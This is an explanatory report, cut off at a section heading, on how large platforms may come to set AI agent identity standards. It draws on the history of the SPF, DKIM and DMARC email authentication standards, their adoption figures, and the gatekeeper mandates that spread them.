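# Dominant Platforms as De Facto Regulators of AI Agent Identity Standards

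## What it means to authenticate an agent, and who can require it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal for a user by taking actions, such as browsing or buying. Agent identity standards are technical rules that let a website check which agent is making a request and who is responsible for it. In late 2026, infrastructure companies, card networks, browser makers, courts and legislatures are still shaping these rules, along with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that publishes most internet protocols. The standards for checking email senders spread slowly while they were voluntary, and their use jumped in 2024, when Gmail and Yahoo made them a condition of delivery. A few large companies may end up setting the rules for agents in the same way.

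### What a website can see

Suppose a user asks an agent to find walking boots in size 42, and the agent requests a product page from a shop's website. The shop's server has two main clues about the caller: the IP address the request came from, and a line of text in the request labelled User-Agent. MDN's *User-Agent* page, a reference for web developers, describes this line as a string that lets servers identify the caller's application, operating system, vendor or version. But whoever writes the calling software chooses the string, and nothing in the protocol checks it.

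The names that software sends to websites were unreliable long before agents. A contributor to *User-Agent Guidelines* (2010), a mailing list thread at the W3C, the main web standards consortium, wrote that Chrome had to include the name of a rival browser, Safari, to work properly on real websites. Agents have the same problem, sometimes for innocent reasons. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent that drives a real browser may need to present itself as that browser for pages to display correctly, even if the company or person running the agent would like the site to distinguish its traffic from other traffic.

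*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 agent products, found that seven published stable User-Agent names and address ranges that a site could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like names together with home or local network addresses, so that their requests looked like a person's. The survey did not test what the agents did in practice. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots that search the web. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting program its own version of the facts, such as a different home town. Then they asked the chatbots about the sites. If an answer contained a home town that only one visitor had received, that visitor had probably supplied the chatbot. Many of the chatbots relied on visitors with ordinary browser names, and some rotated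 through several.

An agent can also falsely identify itself as another, real agent. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) estimated how often this happens to well-known crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) in one institution's traffic. Where at least 90% of a crawler's requests came from a single network, the study treated requests from other networks as probable impostors. It found that 33 of 9,103 requests using the name of Google's crawler were suspect, as were 381 of 15,132 using the name of Baidu's. These rates are low, but they probably understate the problem elsewhere because the institution already filtered out many impostors.

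The IP address is harder to fake, since the shop's reply has to reach it, but it identifies a point of connection rather than who is using it. An agent's operator often rents servers from a cloud company, which rents the same addresses to others. A home address can also be shared by hundreds or even thousands of people, because internet providers ran short of addresses, as Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users*, a study by Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. When a website throttles a shared address because of one badly behaved program, it also slows down the other people using that address. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers throttled shared addresses three times as often as others, although bots made up a smaller share of the traffic on them on average (7% against 13.1%).

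Honest operators lose out too. Nottingham (2026) notes in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that operators who change hosting companies get new addresses and have to rebuild their reputation from nothing. Hoyland and Hendrickson (2025) observe in *Web Bot Auth use Cases* that neither clue lets a site find the owner of a program that causes trouble.

### Five questions about one request

Better evidence would have to settle several things that people tend to lump together as "identity". The shop might want answers to five questions.

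| Question | In the case of the boots | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is calling? | A particular agent product, or a script using its name | Authentication of the software |
| Who operates it? | The company that runs the agent | Authentication of the operator |
| For which user? | The person who wants boots | Authentication of the user |
| With what permission? | Look at prices, or also buy, and up to what sum | Authorisation |
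| With what record of behaviour? | Whether the agent has overloaded sites or placed false orders before | Reputation |

Authentication means checking that a message or request comes from the party it claims to come from. It can apply to the software, the operator or the user, and authenticating one does not authenticate the others. South (2025) therefore treats the agent and the user as separate problems in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. A service has to know both that the agent is genuine and that a real user delegated the task to it. Many agents now work through the user's own login, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user.

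*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a valid credential does not show that an AI model is involved. A credential may also fail to identify a single agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents use one key, a site that receives a bad request can trace it to the key but not to the agent that sent it.

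The question about the operator matters most for responsibility, because an agent cannot be sued or fined. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a remedy called identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company with legal standing and links that identity to the agent or its actions. The paper adds that the link need not be public. The shop could know that a liable party exists without learning its name on every visit, and a court could learn the name later.

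Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. An agent making a purchase needs authorisation from both the user and the shop. The user may have told the agent to buy boots for up to €150, but the shop may still not want agents at its checkout. A record of the user's consent doesn't establish the shop's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the protocols that carry users' consent mostly come from applications built for human users.

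Reputation is the record of past behaviour attached to a party's identifier, so it depends on that identifier staying the same. It is the hardest of the five to standardise, since sites disagree about what counts as bad behaviour. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter sets the scope of a working group on signed agent requests. It covers authenticating the agent and explicitly excludes authenticating the end user, defining a vocabulary for a bot's intentions, and tracking reputation.

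Attestation can apply to all of these. It is a statement by a third party, usually signed, that something is true of an agent, its operator or its user, such as that an auditor tested the agent or that a bank has checked the user's age. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attestation more strictly, as a verifiable claim that the other side can use without trusting the issuer. Few attestations fully meet that definition. The shop can verify that the auditor issued the statement, but it still has to decide whether the auditor's tests were any good. And because the same model can respond differently to the same input, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka and colleagues stress.

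*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a request format that keeps the questions separate. It adds lines for the agent's name, the user it represents (who may stay anonymous), the purpose of the visit, and a token that connects the agent to the user's existing account. Most of these lines would be as easy to fake as the User-Agent line on their own, so the proposal also adds a digital signature.

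### Keys, signatures and domain names

Nearly every scheme for authenticating email or agents rests on the same piece of cryptography. The operator generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. Its software then combines the private key with the text of a message *m* to produce a signature *s*, and sends both. The receiver runs a check on three inputs:

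Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = yes or no

The check passes only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly that text. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. This is safer than a password because the shop never holds a secret that a thief could steal. Signatures also scale better. With passwords, an agent would need a separate arrangement with every site it visits, which Meunier and Major regard as impractical beyond a few partnerships.

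*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, uses keys in this way and reports a simulated attack by an outsider with no credentials. Without an identity check, the attack failed only 20% of the time, when the AI model itself refused. With the check, it failed every time. The second result is almost guaranteed by the design, since the system rejects any request without a key, and it doesn't show whether the system would stop a malicious agent that has one.

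Another limit of a key by itself is that it lets the shop recognise a returning caller but not learn who the caller is. Domain names partly solve this problem. Only one party at a time can hold a domain name, such as example.com, usually by paying a yearly fee to a registration company. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's shared directory of these names. When a computer looks up a name, the DNS returns records about it, most often the IP address of a server, though a record can also hold a short piece of text. Only the domain's holder, or someone with access to the holder's account, is supposed to be able to change its records.

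An operator can therefore publish its public key under its own domain, either in a DNS record or in a file on its website. DKIM, one of the email standards, uses a DNS record, and Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signed agent requests, uses a file. When the signed request for the boots arrives, the shop's server fetches the key from the web address named in the request and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever controls that address published the key that signed the request.

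A valid signature gives the shop a stable identifier that strangers cannot easily use. But Meunier and Major note that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and it does not show whether the agent is benign or its request authorised. A fraudster can register a domain, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain once sites start to block the old one. An eavesdropper who copies a signed message may be able to send it again, which is why signatures usually carry an expiry time. Somebody still has to decide which identifiers deserve trust, and that gives them a good deal of power.

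### How a standard becomes binding

Signing takes operators some effort and checking takes websites some, and each side has little reason to make that effort if few on the other side do. A standard can overcome this problem in three ways.

One way to require authentication is for a gatekeeper to refuse access without it. A gatekeeper is a company that many others must go through to reach users or websites. Gmail is a gatekeeper for email because a business that cannot reach Gmail inboxes cannot reach many of its customers. This route can be quick because the gatekeeper only has to change its own systems and doesn't need a statute or court order.

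The standards route relies on consent. A body such as the IETF publishes a specification, and people adopt it if they find it useful. Even requirements worded as "must" bind only those who choose to follow the specification. The draft by Meunier and Major lets clients decide whether to sign requests and lets websites decide how to treat signed and unsigned ones.

The third route is law, where a legislature or agency imposes a duty and a penalty for breaching it. The people affected usually get published reasons and a right to challenge the decision. But a law applies only within its jurisdiction, and lawmaking tends to be slow. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

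A mandate is a requirement backed by refusal of service or by legal penalty, whoever imposes it. The routes often combine. A gatekeeper may insist on a specification that a standards body published years earlier, and a government may write that specification into law. The same companies can also take part at more than one stage. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and both companies can affect how websites receive agents. Any interested person can object to a draft at the IETF, but companies offer no such process for their decisions about whom to let through.

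A de facto regulator is a private body whose conditions of access work as binding rules although no law gives it that role. Whether a company fits this definition depends on its size. If a single shop blocks all agents, the rule applies only to that shop, and the user can buy elsewhere. If a company that filters traffic for a large share of the web blocks them by default, operators have to meet its conditions or lose access to much of the web, so its policy works roughly like a regulation. There is no sharp line between the two cases.

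The term "de facto regulator" describes a rule's effect on those who must obey it, and a rule with that effect may still be sensible. Some people would reject the word "regulator" because websites choose their filtering service, can often change its settings, and have good reasons to control who uses their servers. Nottingham reports that participants in the IETF discussion disagree on this point. Some think the flood of AI traffic justifies giving sites finer control over bots. Others see an overreach that could hurt people who depend on accessibility tools or agents. They also fear that requiring every bot to authenticate would make it harder for newcomers to start and could push some markets towards centralisation.

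We can compare such rules across email, telephone calls and agents by asking the same questions about each. Who wrote the rule, and who enforced it? The two may differ, and a company that enforces an open standard has less freedom than one that enforces its own. What did people adopt in practice, and what did they adopt only formally? A domain owner can ask receivers to take no action against forged mail and still be counted in the adoption statistics for email policies. Similarly, an operator could sign its agent's requests while hardly any site checks the signatures.

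The remaining question is who could appeal, which is a practical test of accountability. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that when actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, accountability for an action may disappear even if it is still technically possible to attribute it. Nottingham writes that when sites block by IP address, as they do today, a program blocked by mistake gets no information about why it was blocked or what its operator should do next.

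## SPF, DKIM and DMARC before the mandates, 2003 to 2023

Email recipients have long had trouble verifying who sent a message, and websites now have the same problem with agents. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982 and which mail servers use to exchange messages, lets senders give any address as their own. In *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017) report that a message they sent to their own Yahoo account under the address of the US immigration service reached the inbox without a warning.

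Before 2024, three standards against email forgery existed. SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, lists the servers that may send a domain's mail. DKIM, short for DomainKeys Identified Mail, adds a signature to each message. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects both to the address that the recipient sees. Almost nobody outside the US government had to use these standards. Many domain owners ignored them, and many others published policies that blocked very little.

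### One forged email and three checks

An email carries two sender addresses, much as a letter can have one address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects, and bounced mail goes back there. The recipient normally sees only the other address, in the From line. SMTP doesn't require either address to be true, or the two to match, so a fraudster can send a bank's customers a message that appears to come from alerts@bank.example.

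SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is a line of text in the DNS. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, a study of SPF records on more than 12 million domains, explain a record much like this one:

`v=spf1 mx a:mail.bank.example/28 -all`

The term "mx" authorises the servers that receive the bank's mail. The next term authorises a block of 16 IP addresses that includes the server mail.bank.example. The last term, "-all", means that receivers should reject mail from anywhere else. An owner who is less sure of the list can write "~all", which marks other servers as doubtful but does not call for outright rejection.

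When the fraudster's machine connects, the receiving server looks up the SPF record for the domain in the envelope address. If that domain is bank.example, the record does not list the machine and the check fails. But the fraudster can use an envelope address at fraud.example and publish an SPF record for that domain that lists the machine. The check then passes, and the customer still sees alerts@bank.example in the From line.

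DKIM uses the kind of signature that agents can attach to web requests. The bank's server signs each outgoing message and adds a header containing the signature, the signing domain and a "selector", which identifies one of that domain's keys. The receiver fetches the public key from the DNS and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed text. However, the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the From line, so the fraudster can sign as fraud.example and pass. The fraudster can also leave the message unsigned. DKIM doesn't specify how the receiver should treat unsigned mail, and plenty of legitimate mail is unsigned too.

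DMARC connects both checks to the address that the customer sees. The bank publishes another line in the DNS, under the name _dmarc.bank.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

The receiver takes the domain from the From line, looks up its DMARC record, and then requires what the standard calls alignment: the domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From line. One aligned result is enough:

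DMARC passes = (SPF passes and aligns) or (DKIM passes and aligns)

The forged message passes SPF and DKIM for fraud.example, but its From line contains bank.example. Neither result aligns with the From domain, so the message fails DMARC. The bank has used "p=reject" to ask receivers to refuse such messages. With "p=quarantine", it would ask them to treat the messages as suspicious, for example by putting them in the spam folder. With "p=none", it would ask for no action.

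The "rua" part of the record gives an address for reports. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), an article from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that receivers usually send these once a day. The reports help the domain owner find forgers and forgotten servers that send legitimate mail without proper authentication. The usual advice is to start with p=none, use the reports to fix the gaps, and then move to an enforcing policy (quarantine or reject).

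Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. Many students have their university mail forwarded to Gmail or Outlook. Forwarding keeps the original envelope address, but the message now arrives from the university's server. SPF fails because that server is not on the original sender's list of approved servers. The DKIM signature stays valid if the forwarding server doesn't change the text, but even small changes can break it. An administrator told Hu and colleagues that rewrapping the lines of a message may invalidate a signature without changing the meaning.

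Mailing lists cause worse trouble because the messages they relay typically fail DMARC. Most lists add a footer with the list's name and an unsubscribe link, which breaks the DKIM signature. If the list keeps the original envelope address, SPF fails because the list's server is not authorised to send for that domain. If the list substitutes its own envelope address, SPF passes for the list's domain, but DMARC requires a match with the author's domain in the From line.

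| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent directly by the bank | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forged, with the bank's domain on the envelope and no signature | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forged, with the fraudster's domain on the envelope and signature | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Sent by the bank, then forwarded unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sent by a bank employee to a mailing list that adds a footer | Fail, or pass for the list's domain only | Fail | Fail |

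A receiver that rejects every message that fails DMARC will lose some genuine mail. A domain owner who publishes p=reject accepts that risk for everyone who sends mail from the domain. DMARC protects only the exact domain in the From line, so it does not stop a fraudster who registers bank-alerts.example and authenticates mail from it.

### The IETF's first attempt

Work on authenticating domains sped up in early 2003, when a German engineer, Hadmut Danisch, published a proposal called RMX for listing a domain's authorised servers. Others developed variants of it. In CircleID's *2004* (2004), Yakov Shafranovich, a former co-chair of the research group that discussed these proposals, recalls that only two still had a sizable following by the spring of 2004. One was SPF, whose main author, Meng Wong, had built a community of users. The other was Microsoft's Caller ID for Email. That spring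 the IETF opened a working group called MARID ("MTA Authorization Records in DNS", where an MTA is a mail server) to produce a standard. Wong and Microsoft merged their proposals into one called Sender ID. The group had until August to submit a specification.

The group could not agree on which address to check. SPF checked the envelope address, which servers use and people rarely see. Sender ID tried to work out from the message's headers who had most recently put it into the mail system, because banks and other financial companies wanted to protect what customers saw. Many participants doubted that this would work. DMARC later avoided the choice by checking the envelope address or the signature and then comparing the verified domain with the one in the From line.

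The group also disagreed about patents. Microsoft had applied for patents covering parts of Sender ID and offered a free licence, but each developer had to sign an agreement with Microsoft and could not pass the rights on. Open-source software depends on passing rights on, because anyone who receives a program may change it and distribute the result. In an open letter of 2 September 2004, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID*, the Apache Software Foundation refused to implement the standard on these terms. Its projects included SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter. The foundation objected that Microsoft had not disclosed what its pending patents covered, and that developers who asked for a licence would reveal their plans to a competitor. It also complained of a rush to adopt a design with little field experience and no consensus behind it.

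Other refusals followed within days. Cover Pages (2004), an online archive about technical standards, records that the free operating system project Debian declined on 4 September and would have had to remove Sender ID from any software it distributed. The internet provider EarthLink also declined. On 11 September the group's chairs found rough consensus that the group should not ignore the patent claims, although nobody outside Microsoft could say exactly what they were. A few days later AOL, then a very large mail provider, switched its support to SPF but still agreed to publish Sender ID records for its own mail.

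The IETF closed MARID on 22 September 2004. In the closure notice, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*, Hardie (2004) begins with the technical dispute, saying that participants had disagreed from the outset about what a domain should publish and how receivers should check it, and that the available data had not made one choice clearly better. Hardie adds that the licensing question had taken the decision out of "the realm of pure engineering". As one of the IETF directors responsible for the group, Hardie recommended that the rival camps publish their designs as experiments and gather experience. Shafranovich gives more weight to the Apache and Debian letters, which he calls a major factor in the closure. The two accounts are compatible, since a group already split over the design had little reason to settle on the option that came with a disputed patent licence.

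The need for consent was both a strength and a weakness of the standards route. Two organisations that gave their software away could help stop a Microsoft proposal because Microsoft needed their consent, but the same requirement left the IETF without a standard when the deadline had passed. The IETF later published SPF as an experimental specification and, in 2014, as a proposed standard. DKIM grew out of Yahoo's DomainKeys and a similar design from Cisco, and became an IETF specification in 2007, according to *Brief history of email authentication*, a timeline by dmarcian, which sells DMARC services.

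### A government summit without a mandate

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to plan a national "Do Not Email" registry for opting out of unwanted messages. The FTC replied in June 2004 that no such registry could work without authentication, because spammers could hide who they were. Spammers might even use the registry to find working addresses. The FTC proposed a summit on authentication instead.

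The FTC wanted industry to solve the problem. InternetNews' *Do-Not-Spam List Great For Spammers* reported that FTC chairman Timothy Muris hoped internet providers would adopt a standard voluntarily, and could convene a federal advisory committee if none emerged or none worked. The plan the FTC gave Congress took the same approach, with a summit followed by a committee.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) co-hosted the summit on 9 and 10 November 2004. When the agencies scheduled it, most people expected MARID to endorse some form of Sender ID, according to CircleID's *The FTC Authentication Summit*. With MARID gone, the agenda widened, and supporters of five proposed standards took part, as the FTC (2005) later told Congress.

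FTC's *Email Authentication Summit* (2004), the notice for the meeting, listed 30 questions for public comment. Some concerned mechanics, such as forwarding and mailing lists. Others were about whether small internet providers and businesses could afford to take part, whether authentication would make anonymous political speech harder, whether any proposal depended on patents, and whether an industry-wide scheme might break antitrust law. The agency planned to publish the comments. Companies making private arrangements about email had no duty to raise such questions.

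According to Shafranovich, Microsoft hoped the FTC would mandate Sender ID, and brought AOL's renewed endorsement and a letter from 25 email companies and internet providers. The FTC did not impose Sender ID or any other standard. The FTC process thus let outsiders present their views but put no pressure on domain owners to adopt any standard.

### PayPal's private arrangements

In 2007 the industry was still divided over standards. International Business Times' *Yahoo, eBay work to block phishing* reported that earlier defences had failed to catch on because of complexity, cost and infighting over standards. PayPal, the online payments company then owned by eBay, had more reason than most to keep trying, because fraudsters regularly sent phishing messages in its name to obtain customers' passwords. According to figures cited in ClickZ's *In War on Phishing, eBay Completes Journey to Total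 Authentication*, 32% of phishing attacks targeted auction sites and another 25% targeted payment services.

PayPal used both SPF and DomainKeys, but signing its mail did not by itself stop forgeries. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) had explained why. A receiver can trust a message with a valid signature, but an unsigned message may be a forgery or may come from an honest sender who doesn't sign. Signatures offer little protection if the receiver accepts unsigned mail, but rejecting it blocks honest senders who have not adopted the system. The receiver therefore needs to know whether a given sender signs all its mail.

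PayPal solved the problem by telling Yahoo directly. Before Yahoo could block unsigned messages, PayPal and eBay had to be sure that they signed all their legitimate mail, from every machine around the world. This took several months, and Yahoo used its worldwide reach to help them find all the machines. Virus Bulletin's *Phishing on rise, but anti-phishers fighting back* (2008) dates the start of the blocking to October 2007.

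Google followed in July 2008, when Taylor (2008) announced in *Fighting phishing with eBay and PayPal* that Gmail now rejected any message with a paypal.com or ebay.com sender address that failed authentication, rather than sending it to the spam folder. Google had supported DomainKeys since 2004, but Taylor wrote that authentication helped only when large senders signed all their mail. Google had tested the blocking for a few weeks before the announcement, and few people had noticed.

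The arrangements seem to have worked well. Spam Resource's *Where did DMARC come from?* quotes Sam Masiello of Return Path, an email services company, as saying that at one point they blocked an average of 200,000 phishing messages a day. Return Path later helped create DMARC, so it was not a disinterested source, and the figure doesn't count other phishing messages that got through under different names.

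Gmail and Yahoo acted as gatekeepers here, but at the sender's request. They blocked mail that forged PayPal's name but did not penalize small companies for leaving their own mail unsigned. The arrangements also depended on private contacts. Covering a thousand senders and fifty mailbox providers would have required 50,000 agreements, and a small bank might not have known whom to call.

### DMARC comes from a consortium

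With DMARC, a sender no longer had to negotiate with each provider, as PayPal had. It could publish p=reject, and every participating receiver could act on it. An earlier attempt at the same idea, Author Domain Signing Practices, let domain owners publish a policy for DKIM alone. The IETF retired it in 2013.

PayPal organised the first work on DMARC in 2010, and a larger group formed in the spring of 2011. The group's *History* page lists the founding mailbox providers as AOL, Comcast, Gmail, Hotmail, Netease and Yahoo, and the founding senders as American Greetings, Bank of America, Facebook, Fidelity, JPMorgan Chase, LinkedIn and PayPal. Four email security and services organisations also took part. Together, the members ran many of the world's inboxes and sent a lot of the mail that fraudsters imitated. The founders included no universities, mailing list operators or small mail hosts,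 although mailing lists later had some of the worst trouble with the design.

The consortium published its DMARC specification on 30 January 2012, when Gmail, Facebook, LinkedIn and PayPal were already using it. *Landing another blow against email phishing* (Dawes, 2012) reported that about 15% of non-spam messages in Gmail already came from domains protected by DMARC.

The group had hoped for formal standards status, but it submitted the document to the IETF's publication series as an independent submission, which does not require the agreement of an IETF working group. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Kucherawy and Zwicky, 2015) appeared that March as an Informational RFC, which informs the internet community but does not carry the IETF's endorsement as a standard. DMARC got that endorsement only in 2026, more than two years after Gmail and Yahoo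 had started to require DMARC of bulk senders.

A group of large companies, rather than the IETF, wrote DMARC, the rule that connects SPF and DKIM to the From line. They tested it on their own traffic and published it for others to copy without permission. Until 2024, however, almost all other senders could ignore it.

### What domain owners adopted

Researchers can count SPF and DMARC records because anyone can look them up in the DNS. DKIM is harder to count because researchers need a key's selector to find it, and the selector appears only in the domain's signed messages. Most studies scan the million most popular websites in some ranking. The October 2017 figure below comes from *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018). The other figures come from the comparison by Czybik and colleagues, who ran the 2023 scans themselves.

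| Date of scan | Domains scanned | With SPF | With DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Top million (Alexa ranking) | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2015 | Top million (Alexa ranking) | 42.2% | 1.0% |
| October 2017 | Top million (Alexa ranking) | 45.0% | 4.6% |
| 2020 | 2 million from several rankings | 50.7% | 11.5% |
| 2022 | Top million (Alexa ranking) | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| May 2023 | Top million (Tranco ranking) | 60.2% | 22.6% |
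| January to May 2023 | 12.8 million (Tranco ranking) | 56.5% | 13.6% |

Small differences between rows mean little. The 2017 figures count only valid records, and including faulty ones would raise SPF to 49.3%. Another scan in 2015 found SPF on 47% of popular domains, but it excluded domains that cannot receive mail. Hu and Wang round the 2015 figures to 40% for SPF and 1% for DMARC. The change of ranking may also explain some of the apparent jump in DMARC between 2022 and 2023.

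SPF spread steadily but slowly, and after two decades about four in ten popular domains lacked it. DMARC grew much faster from almost nothing, and was nearly five times as common among popular domains in 2023 as in 2017. Czybik and colleagues attribute this growth to recommendations from large mail providers. Any estimate of the 2024 mandate's effect has to account for this earlier growth.

Adoption was lower outside the popular sites. The study described by APNIC scanned 280.3 million active domains in 2023 and found DMARC on 15.9 million, fewer than 6%. That number had risen about 30% in a year. The share of messages covered would be much higher, as Google's 15% in 2012 suggests, because a few large senders account for much of the mail.

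Many DMARC records had the policy p=none, which means that receivers are not asked to act on forged mail. Hu and Wang found this policy in 35,363 of the 45,580 valid records they collected in October 2017. Only about 1% of the top million domains had an enforcing policy. In the larger study of all active domains, the share of DMARC records with p=none fell from 67.7% in 2022 to 55.5% in 2023, but even then only about 7 million of the 280 million domains had an enforcing policy. Most of the improvement came from new adopters who chose strict policies, since existing adopters seldom changed theirs.

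According to the APNIC paper, owners were probably not using p=none as a step towards enforcement. Fewer than half of the DMARC records in 2023 gave an address for reports, without which an owner learns nothing from the trial period. About 29,000 contained placeholder addresses such as youremailaddress@yourdomain.com, presumably because people had copied sample records and never filled them in.

Many SPF records were too permissive. Few organisations need more than a handful of mail servers, but Czybik and colleagues found that about a third of the domains with SPF authorised more than 100,000 IP addresses, and 39 domains explicitly authorised every address on the internet. The large numbers came mostly from SPF's "include" feature, which copies in another domain's list. A company that rents its mail service includes the provider's whole range, and a fraudster who can send from somewhere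 within that range may pass SPF as the company.

Some domain owners had followed bad instructions. The hosting company Bluehost recommended an SPF entry that exceeded the standard's limit on DNS lookups, and more than 68,000 domains used it. The researchers sent nearly 112,000 emails to operators with faulty records. Two weeks later, only about 3% of the faults were gone. Few operators replied, but most of those who did were grateful.

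Receivers were also cautious about blocking mail. Hu and Wang opened accounts with 35 popular email services and sent forged messages to them from their own server, varying the imitated domain and the content. At least some forgeries reached the inbox at 33 services, including Gmail, Yahoo and Apple's iCloud. Even services that performed all three checks often let a forgery through when the imitated domain had no records or a weak policy. Only nine services had any visual warning for unverified mail. When the forged sender was someone the user knew, or someone with an account at the same service, 25 services showed that person's photo, contact card or past messages, which made the forgery more convincing.

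The mailbox providers don't deserve all the blame. In 2017, fewer than half of popular domains had SPF and one in twenty had DMARC, so a service that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have lost a lot of genuine messages. Its users would have noticed that loss before they noticed the drop in forgeries.

### Why so many stayed out

Hu and colleagues wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains to ask for their views, and nine took part. Seven answered open questions in writing and two gave interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Nine volunteers cannot represent the whole group, and the study does not use their answers to estimate how common any opinion was. But they ran mail systems at universities, a payments company and several online services, and the reasons they gave fit the scan results.

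One reason for not adopting the standards was that too few others had. An administrator in a university department did not think DMARC was worth setting up until more people used it. Participants considered the standards helpful but incomplete, partly because of problems with forwarding and mailing lists, and saw no industry consensus that they were the final solution.

The participants also pointed out that the benefits mostly went to other people. When a university publishes an SPF record, it helps Gmail protect its users from mail forged in the university's name. The university's own users benefit when other domains publish records. "If I am an email provider, I am not motivated to set up SPF", said one administrator, who wanted everyone writing to the provider's customers to have set it up. The participants' own systems followed this pattern. Of the eight that the researchers could examine,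 seven performed all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their outgoing mail.

Two participants added that there was no penalty for not adopting the standards. Receivers generally delivered mail from a domain without records unless something else about it looked suspicious. Administrators could therefore put off what was often a lot of work. Some had to go through another organisation to change their DNS records. At large universities, departments bought marketing tools that sent email without telling the central IT office, and someone had to find them all before turning on a strict policy. A mistake could block the university's own mail, and the forgeries the policy was meant to stop usually harmed somebody else. The participant from the payments company thought DMARC was easier to set up than people believed, though a payments company had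 more to gain from it.

The model by Ozment and Schechter expresses this problem in a simple form. Let *x* be the share of users who have already adopted a security technology, *B*(*x*) the benefit to one more adopter, and *c* the cost of adopting. A user joins when

*B*(*x*) > *c*

For a technology such as email authentication, *B*(*x*) rises with *x*. If *B*(0) is below *c*, nobody wants to adopt first, even when everyone would gain if all adopted.

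Here is an invented example. Adopting costs each domain owner 100. It brings a private benefit of 20, perhaps from a slightly better reputation, plus a benefit of 200 times the share already adopting:

*B*(*x*) = 20 + 200*x*

| Share already adopting (*x*) | Benefit | Benefit minus cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −80 | Stay out |
| 0.2 | 60 | −40 | Stay out |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | Break even |
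| 0.6 | 140 | 40 | Join |
| 1 | 220 | 120 | Join |

Setting 20 + 200*x* equal to 100 gives *x* = 0.4. Below that share, nobody joins voluntarily, although each owner would be 120 better off if everyone did. Above it, each new adopter makes joining more attractive to the rest, and adoption continues without outside pressure.

Ozment and Schechter discuss several ways to reach the tipping point. In the invented example, a penalty of just over 80 for not adopting would make even the first owner adopt. Whoever imposed the penalty could drop it once more than 40% had adopted. A partial mandate would require adoption only from enough owners to pass 40% and leave the others to follow. A subsidy or easier software could bring the cost below 20. Alternatively, a group of more than 40% of owners could agree to adopt at the same time.

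A partial mandate can win adoption among those it covers without reaching the tipping point for wider adoption. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure form of web traffic in which a site authenticates itself to the visitor's browser, and merchants widely adopted it. But when Ozment and Schechter wrote in 2006, fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates existed in total, compared with 40 million registered .com names alone. Most sites did not take card payments, so they had no reason to follow.

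The example also ignores differences among domain owners. PayPal lost money and customers' trust to forgeries, so its private benefit was far above 20. If it had been 150, PayPal would have joined even if nobody else had, and in practice it joined with almost no others. These differences help explain why SPF adoption rose gradually instead of staying at zero and then jumping. They also mean that 0.4 is not an estimate of email's tipping point, and that SPF's passing 40% among popular domains around 2015 has no special significance.

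In Hu and colleagues' adaptation of the model for email, early adopters also bear an extra cost because they still have to deal with mail from everyone who has not adopted. This cost falls as others join, but never to zero, because forwarding and mailing lists still break the checks. Nearly 200,000 of the top million sites in the 2017 scan, including office.com, had no mail service of their own, yet a fraudster could still send email in their name. The owners of such domains receive no mail to protect, so their benefit hardly grows when others adopt, and if it starts below the cost, it remains below it.

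Hu and colleagues concluded that adoption was unlikely to spread widely without outside pressure or incentives. They suggested that policymakers or the major email providers might require sensitive organisations, such as banks and government agencies, to publish records. A large mailbox provider could create the missing penalty for non-adoption by changing how it treated incoming mail, as Gmail and Yahoo did for bulk senders in 2024.

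## How Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft made authentication compulsory

Ten years before the 2024 rules, Yahoo changed one line in the DNS and showed how much a single mailbox provider could alter everyone else's email without their consent. The resulting trouble helps explain why the later rules required so little.

### Yahoo's reject policy of 2014

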